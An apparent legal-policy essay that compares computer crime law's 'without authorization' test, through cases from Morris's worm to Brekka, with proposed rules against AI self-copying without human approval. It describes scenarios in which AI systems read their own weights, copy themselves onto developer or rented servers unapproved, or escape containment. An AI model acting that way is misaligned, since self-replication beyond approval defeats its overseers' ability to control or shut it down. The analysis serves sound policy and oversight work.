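# Computer crime law's "without authorization" test as a model for bans on AI self-copying

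## Two rules that turn on permission: computer access and AI copying

In the United States and the United Kingdom, it is a crime to use someone else's computer without *authorization*, meaning permission that makes an otherwise forbidden use of a computer lawful. People use other people's computers all day when they read websites, send mail through other companies' servers and log in to their employers' databases, and the same acts would be crimes without authorization. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), and the British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA). Judges have argued over what counts as authorization since the 1980s, and American courts disagreed about it for decades.

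Scientists and campaigners have proposed a similarly structured rule for artificial intelligence. An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training. Anyone who can read that file and has suitable hardware can run another copy. The worry is that a system might do this by itself, and that the copies would keep running after operators switched off the original. *Replication* means making another running copy of an AI system, or a stored copy that can be run. An *approval clause* forbids an AI system from replicating itself without human approval. Much as with computer access, whether the copying is lawful depends on permission. The two main proposals do not refer to computer crime law, so the comparison is an inference from their wording and may fail in places.

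### The proposals on copying

The later clauses draw on one from March 2024, in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as the IDAIS-Beijing statement. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The first of its five red lines rules out systems that could copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other four concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and the deception of designers or regulators. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University.

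IDAIS counts both exact duplicates and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities as copies, so a model that trained its own successor would fall under the rule even if the two files had nothing in common. Humans must also assist with the copying as well as approve it. Taken literally, this means a system that got approval and then did all the work alone would still break the rule, though it is hard to tell whether the signatories wanted that. The red line covers what a system is "able to" do, which makes it a capability rule (a limit on what developers may build) more than a conduct rule (a limit on what a system does on a given day).

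The second text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage and launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. The Call itself urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The copying clause is one of several examples in the answers to frequent questions. It would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit the clause to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, presumably the IDAIS one, but their version omits "assistance" and replaces "approval" with "authorization", which is also the CFAA's word, probably by coincidence. They add that the campaign endorses no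 specific red line and that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together.

Neither text is law. No legislature enacted the IDAIS statement, though AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, labels it "enacted", and its signatories could bind only themselves. Governments used similar words at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In their ministerial statement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems that evade human oversight, including by replicating "without explicit human approval or permission", but they did not prohibit anything. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put the number of nations at 27 and described a plan to develop shared risk thresholds.

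Some of the AI bills that members of the US Congress drafted in 2026 come close to an approval clause. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and to report certain incidents to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lieu's examples include a system that gains access to its own weights without their authorization. A system that can read its weights has much of what it needs to copy itself, so this trigger comes one step before replication. The consequences fall on the company, which would have to report the incident, could receive a shutdown order, and would face civil penalties of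 up to $20 million a day for defying that order. The bill does not make copying an offence, and its list of definitions does not include "authorization".

Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would also require permission, but for self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relied on CNBC's report and had not seen the bill. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. People who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system would face criminal penalties. The bill would also include controls to keep models from escaping laboratories, but Stan mentions no separate rule on copying.

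*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a more sweeping bill, does not mention self-copying either. The bill would ban superintelligent systems no matter who approved of them, pause other advanced development until a new agency has written rules, and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), who considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after the pause. Two milder bills would gather information. The Office of Rep. Whitesides announced one in August 2026 to track AI self-improvement. The other, an earlier Senate proposal, would have had officials analyse "self-replication capabilities", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight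 into frontier AI*. All of these are federal proposals, and state legislatures or other countries may have gone further.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants superintelligence prohibited, published a draft international treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles, and none of them, as summarised, deals with a system that copies itself. The treaty would instead regulate training runs according to their size, measured in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A run above 10²² operations would need a report to a technical body and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. MIRI specifies which act needs approval, above what size, and from whom, details that the two replication clauses lack.

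### Why not simply ban copying?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a 2026 text, would ban any AI system whose design lets it self-replicate, whether or not anyone has given permission. A coalition that included faith groups, labor unions and progressive advocacy organisations ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Statement of shared principles on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

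A ban on all copying would stop ordinary deployment, because companies run AI by copying it. When more customers arrive, a provider loads the same weights onto more machines, and backups are copies too. A single job can also occupy many instances. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during one safety exercise. The Declaration avoids banning ordinary deployment by targeting only *self*-copying, but that category becomes unclear once software controls when to start another instance and no engineer is involved. Drafters who want to allow routine copying and forbid the rest need a way to distinguish them, and human approval is the obvious candidate. Legislators had the same difficulty with computer access in the 1980s, and they also made permission the test.

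### The access statutes

Congress passed the first version of the American statute in October 1984 and revised it as the CFAA two years later. Ten more acts have amended it, most recently in 2020. It is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and subsection (a) contains seven groups of offences, from espionage to extortion.

The most relevant provision, (a)(2), applies to anyone who deliberately "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and gets information by doing so, whether from certain financial or credit records, a federal department or agency, or any "protected computer". The last category largely covers the other two, because it includes every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one outside the United States. In practice, that means nearly everything with an internet connection. The prosecutor need not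 show damage or fraud. Because people access computers constantly and the provision covers so many of them, authorization is almost the only thing that distinguishes a crime from ordinary computer use.

A person can violate (a)(2) in two ways. The first is to access a computer with no authorization at all, as a stranger does by guessing a password. The second is to *exceed authorized access*, which subsection (e)(6) defines as entering a computer with authorization and then using that access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Suppose a hospital clerk with a valid login opens a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. She entered with permission, but whether she was entitled to the file might depend on whether the system let her open it, what the staff handbook allowed, or why she looked, and (e)(6) does not settle which. Congress did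 not define "authorization" or "entitled", the words on which the definition depends, although it defined fourteen other terms in subsection (e).

A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. After an earlier conviction under the section, the maximum is ten years. Subsection (g) also lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue within two years for compensation or an injunction, provided the conduct involved one of five listed factors, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. So a company suing a former employee and a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence both rely on the phrase "without authorization". A judge who reads the phrase broadly to help the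 company also widens the crime, at least in principle. Much of the trouble in the later case law comes from this double use.

The British Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act (CMA) in 1990. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform a function in order to get access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Unlike Congress, Parliament defined unauthorised access. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and does not have consent from someone who is.

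### Four parts of each rule

An access offence and an approval clause break down into the same four parts: an act, a permission, someone who gives the permission, and a *mental element*, which is what the accused must have known or intended for the act to be a crime. This breakdown is an analytical device that none of the texts use. The following sections cover the parts roughly in this order.

| Part | U.S. Code, section 1030(a)(2) | IDAIS red line | AI Kill Switch Act trigger |
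|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | Copying itself, or creating a system of similar or greater abilities | Gaining access to its own weights |
| Permission | "Authorization", undefined | "Explicit" approval, plus assistance | "Authorization", undefined |
| Permission-giver | Not stated | A human, not further specified | The developer or operator |
| Mental element | Intent | Not stated | None for people; the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend |

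Deciding whether the regulated act occurred is, if anything, harder under the approval clauses than under computer crime law. It can be unclear what counts as access to a computer, but applying "similar or greater abilities" requires measuring abilities, and two evaluators could disagree in good faith about the result.

Requiring "explicit" approval for AI copying would exclude implied consent, which most lawful access to computers relies on. People open a newspaper's public website, for example, without writing to ask permission. Excluding implied consent would remove one source of dispute, but it would not settle the scope of a permission once given. If an engineer tells a system to use as many machines as the job needs, it is still unclear whether she has explicitly approved the fiftieth copy.

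The replication proposals are least clear about who can give permission. If a rule requires only a human's approval, a customer could give it, and so could a thief who has stolen the weights. Lieu's bill narrows the choice to the developer or operator, which may be different companies with different wishes. Khanna would let a federal agency decide on self-improvement.

Neither the IDAIS red line nor the Global Call's example includes a mental element. That is natural in a statement of principle, but a criminal statute would normally need one, and it is not obvious whether the state of mind that counts should be that of the developer who built the system, the operator who ran it or, more awkwardly, the system itself. Under the "able to" wording, a developer could cross the line unknowingly by training a model that turned out more capable than expected.

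## The Morris worm and the first prosecutions of self-copying programs

Courts have already dealt with people who released programs that copied themselves without permission. The best-known American case began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the Internet and brought many machines to a halt. It was a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself, unlike a *virus*, which attaches itself to other software. A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The court considered what counts as access without authorization and how much of the result the accused must have intended.

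### A limit that failed

Morris wanted to show how weak network security was. His worm entered other machines through programming errors he had found in two common utilities, one that delivered email and one called *finger*, which gave out basic information about a computer's users. It also guessed passwords and exploited arrangements that let some users move between "trusted" machines without one. Morris released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

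Morris did not want anyone to notice the worm, so he tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the target already had a copy, and it was supposed to move on if the target answered yes. But administrators could have kept the worm out by programming their machines to answer yes falsely, so Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a yes. He also counted on operators shutting down their machines every week or two, which would kill any copies that had built up.

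Neither one in seven nor any other fixed ratio could cap the number of copies, because more copies make more contacts. Suppose that each running copy contacts seven already infected machines an hour (the figure is invented for illustration). One of those contacts produces another copy, so the total doubles every hour. If each machine starts with one copy, the average machine has 64 after six hours and more than a thousand after ten. A ratio of one in seventy would only have slowed the growth to 10% an hour. The average machine would then have had about ten copies after one day and nearly a hundred after two, still well before the weekly shutdown.

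The ratio was one of several faults in the program. *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley's analysis of a reconstruction of the code at the University of Utah, describes the mechanism a little differently from the court. In its account, one in seven new copies skipped the check and became "immortal". When two copies met, a random draw decided which should quit, but the loser kept working for some time first. New copies also did not inherit their parents' record of infected machines, so they kept trying to reinfect them. Within an hour or two, an infected machine could be running little except the worm.

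When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. Press reports put the number of infected machines at about 6,000, or roughly a tenth of the Internet. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced this shaky figure in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT, which someone had then extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. He put the total losses between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in staff time and lost computing time, since the worm did not destroy files.

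The trial judge spared Morris prison and sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

### What counted as unauthorized access

Before the trial, it was unclear whether the CFAA applied to worms. No federal statute specifically covered self-copying programs, and GAO doubted whether sending one by email would count as unauthorized access, because email was "a nominally authorized means of entry".

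Morris made a similar argument on appeal. The provision used against him, an earlier version of subsection (a)(5)(A), punished access "without authorization" but not exceeding authorized access. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which let him send email to other machines on the network and make finger queries. He argued that he had, at most, exceeded his authorized access to that network.

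The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because Morris had not used either utility "in any way related to their intended function". The programs were meant for sending mail and looking up users, but he had found holes in both and used them to get into other computers. Commentators call this reasoning the *intended-function test*, under which permission to use a program for its purpose does not extend to exploiting its faults. The judges accepted that some uses of email or finger might fall in a "nebulous area" between having no authorization and exceeding it, but they thought Morris's conduct was well outside that area.

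The courts also considered permission machine by machine, so Morris's permission to use computers at Cornell did not cover the others that the worm reached. The trial judge had said that Morris might have merely exceeded his authorization when he first inserted the worm. But it then spread to computers where he had no account and "no authority, express or implied" to release it, and it guessed passwords to get into some of them.

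Morris replied that Congress had aimed the provision at "outsiders", people with no access to any of the computers it protected. The term came from a Senate report, but the same report gave the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI. The judges concluded that lawful access to one protected computer did not excuse breaking into another. Morris had also weakened his argument by conceding guilt under a different provision, (a)(3), which likewise required access without authorization.

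The trial judge had not defined "authorization" for the jury. The appeals court saw no need for a definition because the word was "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning", though later judges found its meaning less clear.

The intended-function test worked well in Morris's case because nobody could plausibly claim that a flaw in a mail program was there to let strangers run code. It would probably work less well for AI copying, because cloud software includes commands designed to start another instance. An AI system that used one of these commands without anyone's approval would still be using it for its intended function.

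### Intending to enter, not to damage

Morris also argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause harm. The argument was serious because he had limited the worm's copying to keep machines from crashing. The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization and thereby damages information or blocks authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000. The question was whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the damage.

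The Second Circuit compared the text with the 1984 version, which put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The judges took this to mean that only the access had to be intentional. This reading also fit the purpose of the change, which was to protect people who access someone else's files by accident. Some evidence supported Morris's view, including a House committee's description of the offence as "malicious damage", but the judges gave it less weight than the change in wording.

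Morris's failed attempt to limit the worm's copying was no defence. Because he had deliberately entered computers without permission, he was responsible for the consequences of his bug. Lawmakers who turn an approval clause into a criminal offence will likewise have to decide whether a developer must have intended the spread or only the unapproved copying. If intending the copying is enough, a developer who deliberately allowed it would be liable for a runaway spread, however hard they had tried to contain it. Requiring the spread to be intentional too would probably let most developers whose containment failed go free.

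### Damage becomes a separate offence

In 1994 Congress replaced the provision with one that did not depend on access. The new text, reproduced in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* (1994), covered people who knowingly transmitted a program, code or command, intending it to damage a computer or deny its use. The offense required that those who "own or are responsible for" the receiving system had not authorized the transmission of the harmful part. A sender who was reckless rather than malicious could get up to a year in prison. The Senate Judiciary Committee later described the provision as a ban on transmitting "harmful computer viruses".

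Congress rewrote the offence again in 1996. Under the current (a)(5)(A), it is a crime to knowingly transmit code and, as a result, "intentionally" cause damage without authorization. Two other offences, (a)(5)(B) and (C), cover reckless and unintended damage, but they apply only to people who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Morris would probably face one of those two charges today, because he meant to enter the machines but not to crash them.

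In the main damage offence, "without authorization" describes the damage rather than the access. Costa (2017) explained the difference in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, writing for another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. Thomas was a software company's IT operations manager and had full access to its network. Upset that the company had fired a colleague, he spent a weekend deleting more than 600 files, disabling backups and changing a setting so that staff would later lose remote access. Repairs cost over $130,000. He argued that he had permission to damage the system because deleting files and taking systems offline were part of his job.

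Costa agreed that routine deletions were authorized but held that they did not excuse the rest. The offence applies when a person intentionally causes damage and has "no permission to engage in that particular act of damage". Judging permission act by act would also suit an approval clause. Approval for one copy or batch would then not carry over to the next.

### The British case: Christopher Pile

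British prosecutors had a provision that fitted self-copying programs better. Section 3 of the CMA, as it then stood, made it an offence to do anything with criminal intent that caused "an unauthorised modification of the contents of any computer" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Denial of Service attacker sentenced to curfew*). As with access, whether a modification was unauthorised depended on entitlement and consent. A virus that writes itself into another computer's files changes that computer's contents, so there is little room to argue about whether it has "accessed" anything.

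Christopher Pile, an unemployed programmer from Plymouth known as the Black Baron, wrote two viruses, Pathogen and Queeg. He also wrote SMEG, an encryption engine that made viruses harder to detect. He uploaded infected programs to bulletin boards, the dial-up services on which people exchanged software, and other users downloaded them. Bates (1996), the prosecution's expert witness, described the investigation in *Regina v Christopher Pile*. Police found Pile's computer on top of a wardrobe at another man's address, with almost everything on it wiped. The virus source code was in an encrypted file on a disk that had come with a mouse. When officers asked about the file, Pile spoke to his solicitor, confessed and gave them the password.

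Every copy of the viruses carried a generation number that rose as they spread, and the destructive part was set to run at generation 31. Bates examined more than sixty specimens and found one, from a college in Nottinghamshire, that had reached generation 27. One company lost £500,000, according to *'Mad boffin' jailed over computer virus havoc* (Victor, 1995).

Pile pleaded guilty to five charges of unauthorised access, five of unauthorised modification and one of incitement. In November 1995 the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, the first custodial sentence in the UK for writing and distributing viruses. He received concurrent six-month terms for the first ten charges and another twelve months for incitement, for releasing SMEG for other virus writers to use. The judge stressed that SMEG was already in circulation and that nobody could call it back. People who worry about AI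 systems copying themselves make much the same point.

One of the ten charges concerned Microprose, a software publisher whose Pathogen infection came from a source with no known connection to any bulletin board Pile had used. Bates concluded that prosecutors need not trace a virus's route from its author to its victim. That may be right, but Pile pleaded guilty, so no court had to rule on it. The issue is bound to recur with self-copying software, because the author does not choose the later victims and usually does not know who they are.

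### Whose permission mattered

Morris and Pile broke the law because the owners of the receiving computers had not agreed to what the programs did there. Whether anyone had approved the copying was irrelevant. Either man could have copied his program any number of times on his own computers without committing these offences. Neither case decided this point, which is an inference from the statutes. The 1994 text supports it most directly because it made liability depend on the consent of whoever owned or was responsible for the receiving system.

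State law probably leaves the same gap. In *Cybercrime's Scope*, Kerr (2003) found that Congress and all fifty states had passed computer crime statutes, all of which used unauthorized access as a trigger. Even a bill aimed specifically at viruses, the Computer Virus Eradication Act of 1989, would not have banned copying itself. According to GAO, it would have prohibited inserting harmful commands into a program, or knowingly passing on such a program to someone who did not know about them.

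Rented servers raise the same issue. A cloud provider agrees in advance that customers may load and run software on its servers. Suppose an AI system uses its developer's valid account to rent a server at the normal price and starts a copy of itself there. This is probably not a computer crime, because the provider has agreed to the use and suffered no damage. The exception would be if the provider's terms forbid this use and a court treats a breach of terms as a lack of authorization. An approval clause, however, would forbid the copy if no human had approved it.

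Morris might have escaped liability under a rule that required only human approval for self-copying. He wrote his worm and released it on purpose, so he approved of its copying, though not of the amount.

| | A human approved the copying | No human approved the copying |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine's owner agreed** | Ordinary deployment: neither rule applies | An AI system copies itself onto its developer's own or rented servers: approval clause only |
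| **The machine's owner did not agree** | A person releases a worm: computer crime law only | An AI system breaks into an outside machine and copies itself there: both rules, in principle |

AI models entered outside systems in several incidents in 2026, and it is not obvious who committed the access in such cases. But unapproved copying may be easier inside the developer's own data centre, because the weights and suitable hardware are already there. Morris's worm had to break into other people's computers to spread widely, whereas an AI system at a large company could make thousands of copies using only machines that its developer had the right to use.

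## Four readings of "without authorization" in US courts before 2021

When the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, it thought "authorization" was too ordinary a word to need defining. Over the next three decades, judges and scholars gave it at least four meanings. On the *code-based reading*, access is unauthorized only if the user gets past a technical barrier, such as a password. On the *contract-based reading*, access is unauthorized if it breaks written terms or a policy. On the *agency-based reading*, an employee's access becomes unauthorized once the employee acts against the employer's interests. On the *norms-based reading*, access is unauthorized if it breaks the shared understanding of what a system is open for.

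The four can give different answers to the same case, such as that of the curious hospital clerk who opened a neighbour's medical file.

| Reading | Was the clerk's access unauthorized? |
|---|---|
| Code-based | No, because her login opened the file |
| Contract-based | Yes, if the staff handbook limits her to files she needs for work |
| Agency-based | Yes, if snooping breached her duty of loyalty to the hospital |
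| Norms-based | Probably, because most people understand that staff may open medical files only for work |

All the cases below predate the proposals on AI copying, so applying any of the readings to an approval clause requires inference.

### Breaking written terms

The contract-based reading came out of lawsuits between businesses. The best-known is *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc*, in which Coffin (2001) wrote for the First Circuit, another federal appeals court. In 2000, several employees of EF, a student travel company, left for a new competitor, Explorica. One of them, Philip Gormley, had been EF's vice president of information strategy and wanted Explorica to undercut EF's prices. He considered typing in the prices from brochures or looking up each tour on EF's website. Instead, he had a consultancy called Zefer write a *scraper*, a program that collects information from web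 pages automatically. It sent more than 30,000 queries to EF's site and collected 60,000 lines of data.

Anyone could look up the same prices on EF's site. The trial judge nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction, because scraping fell outside the "reasonable expectations" of EF and its ordinary users. On appeal, Explorica asked for the intended-function test from *Morris*. Coffin declined to choose between the two tests. He wrote in a footnote that the meaning of "without authorization" had "proven to be elusive", and he decided the case on the other kind of wrongful access, which is exceeding authorized access.

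Coffin's reasoning depended on a promise in Gormley's old employment papers not to disclose any information whose use "might reasonably be construed to be contrary to the interests of EF". The scraper relied on EF's tour codes, such as "GTF" and "LPM", which appeared in the site's web addresses but looked like gibberish to outsiders. Gormley had also explained to Zefer how the price pages worked. Coffin accepted that someone might in theory have collected the codes by hand, but he thought that using them wholesale went beyond any authorized use of the site. EF would therefore probably win at trial, so the injunction stood.

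Kerr called this reasoning "opaque, if not tortured". The terms that Coffin quoted dealt with keeping secrets, not with who could visit a public website. Two years later, in Zefer's own appeal, the First Circuit explained that Explorica had exceeded its access because confidential information obtained in breach of the agreement had made the scraping easier. The judges also rejected the trial court's test, as Mondaq's *Circuit Court Rejects Reasonable Expectations Test* (2003) reported. But they added, in a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan, that an "explicit statement on the website restricting access" could establish a lack of authorization, so website owners could set the limits themselves in writing.

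Some trial judges required even less to find access unauthorized. In a 1998 case that Kerr describes, a company had collected the email addresses of AOL's customers to send them advertising, which AOL's terms of service forbade. The judge found in one sentence that breaking the terms made the access unauthorized. Two years later, a New York judge considered a search robot that the internet provider Verio had used to collect contact details from Register.com, a competitor. He did not think that Register.com's terms forbade the robot, but he still found the access unauthorized because Register.com objected to it, as shown by the lawsuit it filed after Verio had already run the robot.

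The contract-based reading is troubling because it lets private companies write criminal law. Few people read the terms they accept online, and Kerr warned that this interpretation could make millions of Americans criminals for the way they sent email and browsed the web. One of his examples of a contractual limit is an adult website that asks visitors to confirm they are at least eighteen. A seventeen-year-old who clicks "yes" breaks the condition for entry, and if that makes the access unauthorized, lying about age could be a federal crime.

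A jury convicted the defendant on the theory in *United States v. Drew* (2009), but a federal trial judge in California set the conviction aside. The judge found that basing the offence on a breach of a website's terms made it too vague. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what conduct it forbids. The ruling was a strong warning to prosecutors, although a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

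If "without human approval" worked like a contract term, a copy would be unapproved whenever it broke a written instruction, such as the operator's usage policy or a cloud provider's terms. Operators could update such rules quickly, but a loose phrase like "use computing resources responsibly" might decide whether a copy was lawful. Under the reasoning in the Verio case, an operator could even make a copy unapproved by objecting to it afterwards.

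### Disloyal employees

Employees who take or destroy company data usually have a valid password and often break no written rule about computers. In 2000 a trial judge in Washington State found another way to hold them liable in *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage*, a case Kerr recounts. An employee named Eric Leland had allegedly emailed his employer's trade secrets to a competitor that was hiring him away. The judge applied a rule from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, an agent's authority ends when he secretly acquires interests adverse to those of the person he acts for, or commits a serious breach of loyalty. Leland's permission to use the computers therefore ended when he began working for the competitor, even though his employer did not know and his password still worked.

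The Seventh Circuit adopted this approach in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). Wisconsin Law Journal's *Deleting data violates law* (2006) sets out the allegations. Jacob Citrin looked for properties for a real estate company to buy, and the company lent him a laptop. He decided to quit and start his own business, in breach of his contract. Before returning the laptop, he ran a secure-erasure program that overwrote the files so that nobody could recover them. The company had no other copies, and some of the files would have revealed his misconduct.

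The trial judge dismissed the suit, but Judge Richard Posner revived it. Posner reasoned that Citrin lost his authorization to use the laptop when he "resolved to destroy files" in violation of his duty of loyalty, because his disloyalty ended the employment relationship that was the only basis for his permission. Posner called the difference between access without authorization and exceeding authorized access "paper thin, but not quite invisible". He put Citrin in the first category, along with outside hackers.

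On this reading, an employee who changes his mind can commit a crime by typing the same keystrokes on the same laptop that were lawful earlier that day. A commentary in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2006) pointed out that many employees use a company laptop for personal business and would want to wipe it before returning it. They could face up to ten years in prison under the Act for doing so. An employee who smashed the laptop would not violate the Act, because he would neither access the computer nor transmit anything to it. Kerr thought that the *Shurgard* rule would in effect criminalize any non-work use of an employer's computer.

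In *LVRC Holdings LLC v. Brekka*, Ikuta (2009) rejected the agency-based reading for the Ninth Circuit. Christopher Brekka handled internet marketing for LVRC, which ran a residential addiction treatment centre in Nevada, and had his own consulting businesses. While negotiating to buy a stake in LVRC, he emailed himself and his wife company documents, including a financial statement and a list of past and current patients. LVRC had no written employment agreement with him and no guidelines against emailing documents to personal computers. The talks failed, Brekka left, and LVRC sued.

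Ikuta started with a dictionary, which defined authorization as "permission or power granted by an authority". The employer grants the permission, so she reasoned that the employer must also be the one to end it. She found nothing in the CFAA to suggest that permission lapses when an employee decides to use the computer against the employer's interests. She concluded that people act without authorization if they never had permission to use the computer for any purpose, or if they keep using it after the employer has withdrawn permission. LVRC had done nothing to withdraw Brekka's permission while he worked there.

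Ikuta also relied on the *rule of lenity*, the principle that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. *Brekka* was a civil suit, but the same words define the crime, so she asked how her interpretation would treat a criminal defendant. An employee who still had permission "would have no reason to know" that disloyalty had turned personal use of a computer into a federal offence. This convincingly answers *Citrin*, where the employee's permission ended without anyone telling him. But her interpretation gave LVRC no remedy under the CFAA for the loss of its patient list, and the trial judge had declined to rule on its state-law claims.

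Under the *Citrin* rule, an AI system with standing approval to copy itself would lose that approval as soon as it began working against its operator. The rule would cover the systems people worry about most, but a prosecutor would need evidence of the system's aim when it made the copy. Under the *Brekka* rule, the approval would last until a human withdrew it. A withdrawal is much easier to prove than an aim, but every copy made before anyone noticed the problem would count as approved.

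### The split over use policies

*Brekka* did not settle whether employees who break a policy on computer use exceed authorized access. Ikuta wrote that a person who may use a computer "for certain purposes but goes beyond those limitations" has exceeded authorized access. This made no difference to Brekka because LVRC had set no such limits, but many employers do. Each federal appeals court covers a group of states and does not bind the others, and they reached opposite conclusions on the question.

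The Eleventh Circuit read the CFAA broadly in *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), as did the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. John*. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit read it narrowly in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), often called *Nosal I*. It held that employees do not violate the CFAA by using a work computer for personal reasons, even if a workplace rule reserves it for official business. The opinion gave examples of common activities that such rules prohibit. The Fourth Circuit in *WEC Carolina* and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Valle* (2015) also read the statute narrowly. Proskauer, another law firm, counted nine appeals courts that had taken a position.

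| Appeals court | Main case | Can breaking a use policy violate the CFAA? |
|---|---|---|
| First | *Explorica* | Yes |
| Fifth | *John* | Yes |
| Seventh | *Citrin* | Yes |
| Eighth | – | Yes |
| Eleventh | *Rodriguez* | Yes |
| Second | *Valle* | No |
| Fourth | *WEC Carolina* | No |
| Sixth | *Royal Truck* | No |
| Ninth | *Nosal I* | No |

The five courts that read the phrase broadly did not share one theory. *Explorica* relied on a confidentiality agreement and *Citrin* on an employee's duty of loyalty, and neither opinion was about an ordinary computer-use policy. Proskauer's count is better read as a list of courts that would let an employer's wishes limit access than as support for a single rule.

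The narrow courts distinguished between limits on access to information and limits on its later use. Two older cases that Kerr discusses suggest that much can depend on how an employer words its rules. In 1987 a Washington State court reversed the conviction of Laurence Olson, a police officer who had printed the driver's licence photographs of female college students from a police database. His department's policy forbade certain uses of the data but did not make permission to access the computer conditional on how the data was used. In 1997 the First Circuit considered an Internal Revenue Service employee who had looked through the tax returns of friends and enemies. His workplace rules said that he could access the database only for work. The judges rejected the charges for other reasons but remarked that he had "unquestionably exceeded authorized access".

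The two men had done much the same thing. If the difference lay in the wording of their employers' rules, an employer could turn a use limit into an access limit by redrafting one sentence. The narrow position has this weakness as long as written rules can limit access at all. The broad position had a worse problem, because it could make reading the news at work a crime. Until the Supreme Court sided with the courts that took the narrow position in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an employee in Georgia risked prosecution for conduct that did not violate the CFAA in California.

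### Getting past a technical barrier

Kerr had proposed a way to resolve these disputes in 2003, when the main cases on contracts and disloyalty were still recent. A computer's owner, he wrote, can limit what people do with it by code or by contract. He compared a limit in code to a locked door, and a limit in a contract to an open door with a sign telling strangers to stay out. He argued that only bypassing a limit in code should count as access without authorization.

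A user can do this by posing as somebody else, usually by entering that person's username and password, or by exploiting a flaw in a program. In a *buffer overflow*, for example, the attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites part of the program in the computer's memory, and the computer then runs the attacker's data as if it were the original code. On Kerr's account, Morris's conviction would stand because he exploited holes in the mail and finger programs, but Explorica and Leland would not have violated the statute.

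Kerr combined this narrow view of authorization with a very broad view of access, which covered any command that the other computer carries out. Visiting a website or calling up a login screen would count. Courts had tried to narrow the word "access" instead and had run into difficulty. A Kansas court found that a man who had reached a telephone company's password prompt had not accessed its computer, because nothing showed that he had got any further. A Washington State court found that a man who had repeatedly dialled a telephone company's computer and guessed at access codes had accessed it, whether or not any guess was right. Kerr preferred to count all such contact as access and use the authorization test to separate lawful from unlawful access.

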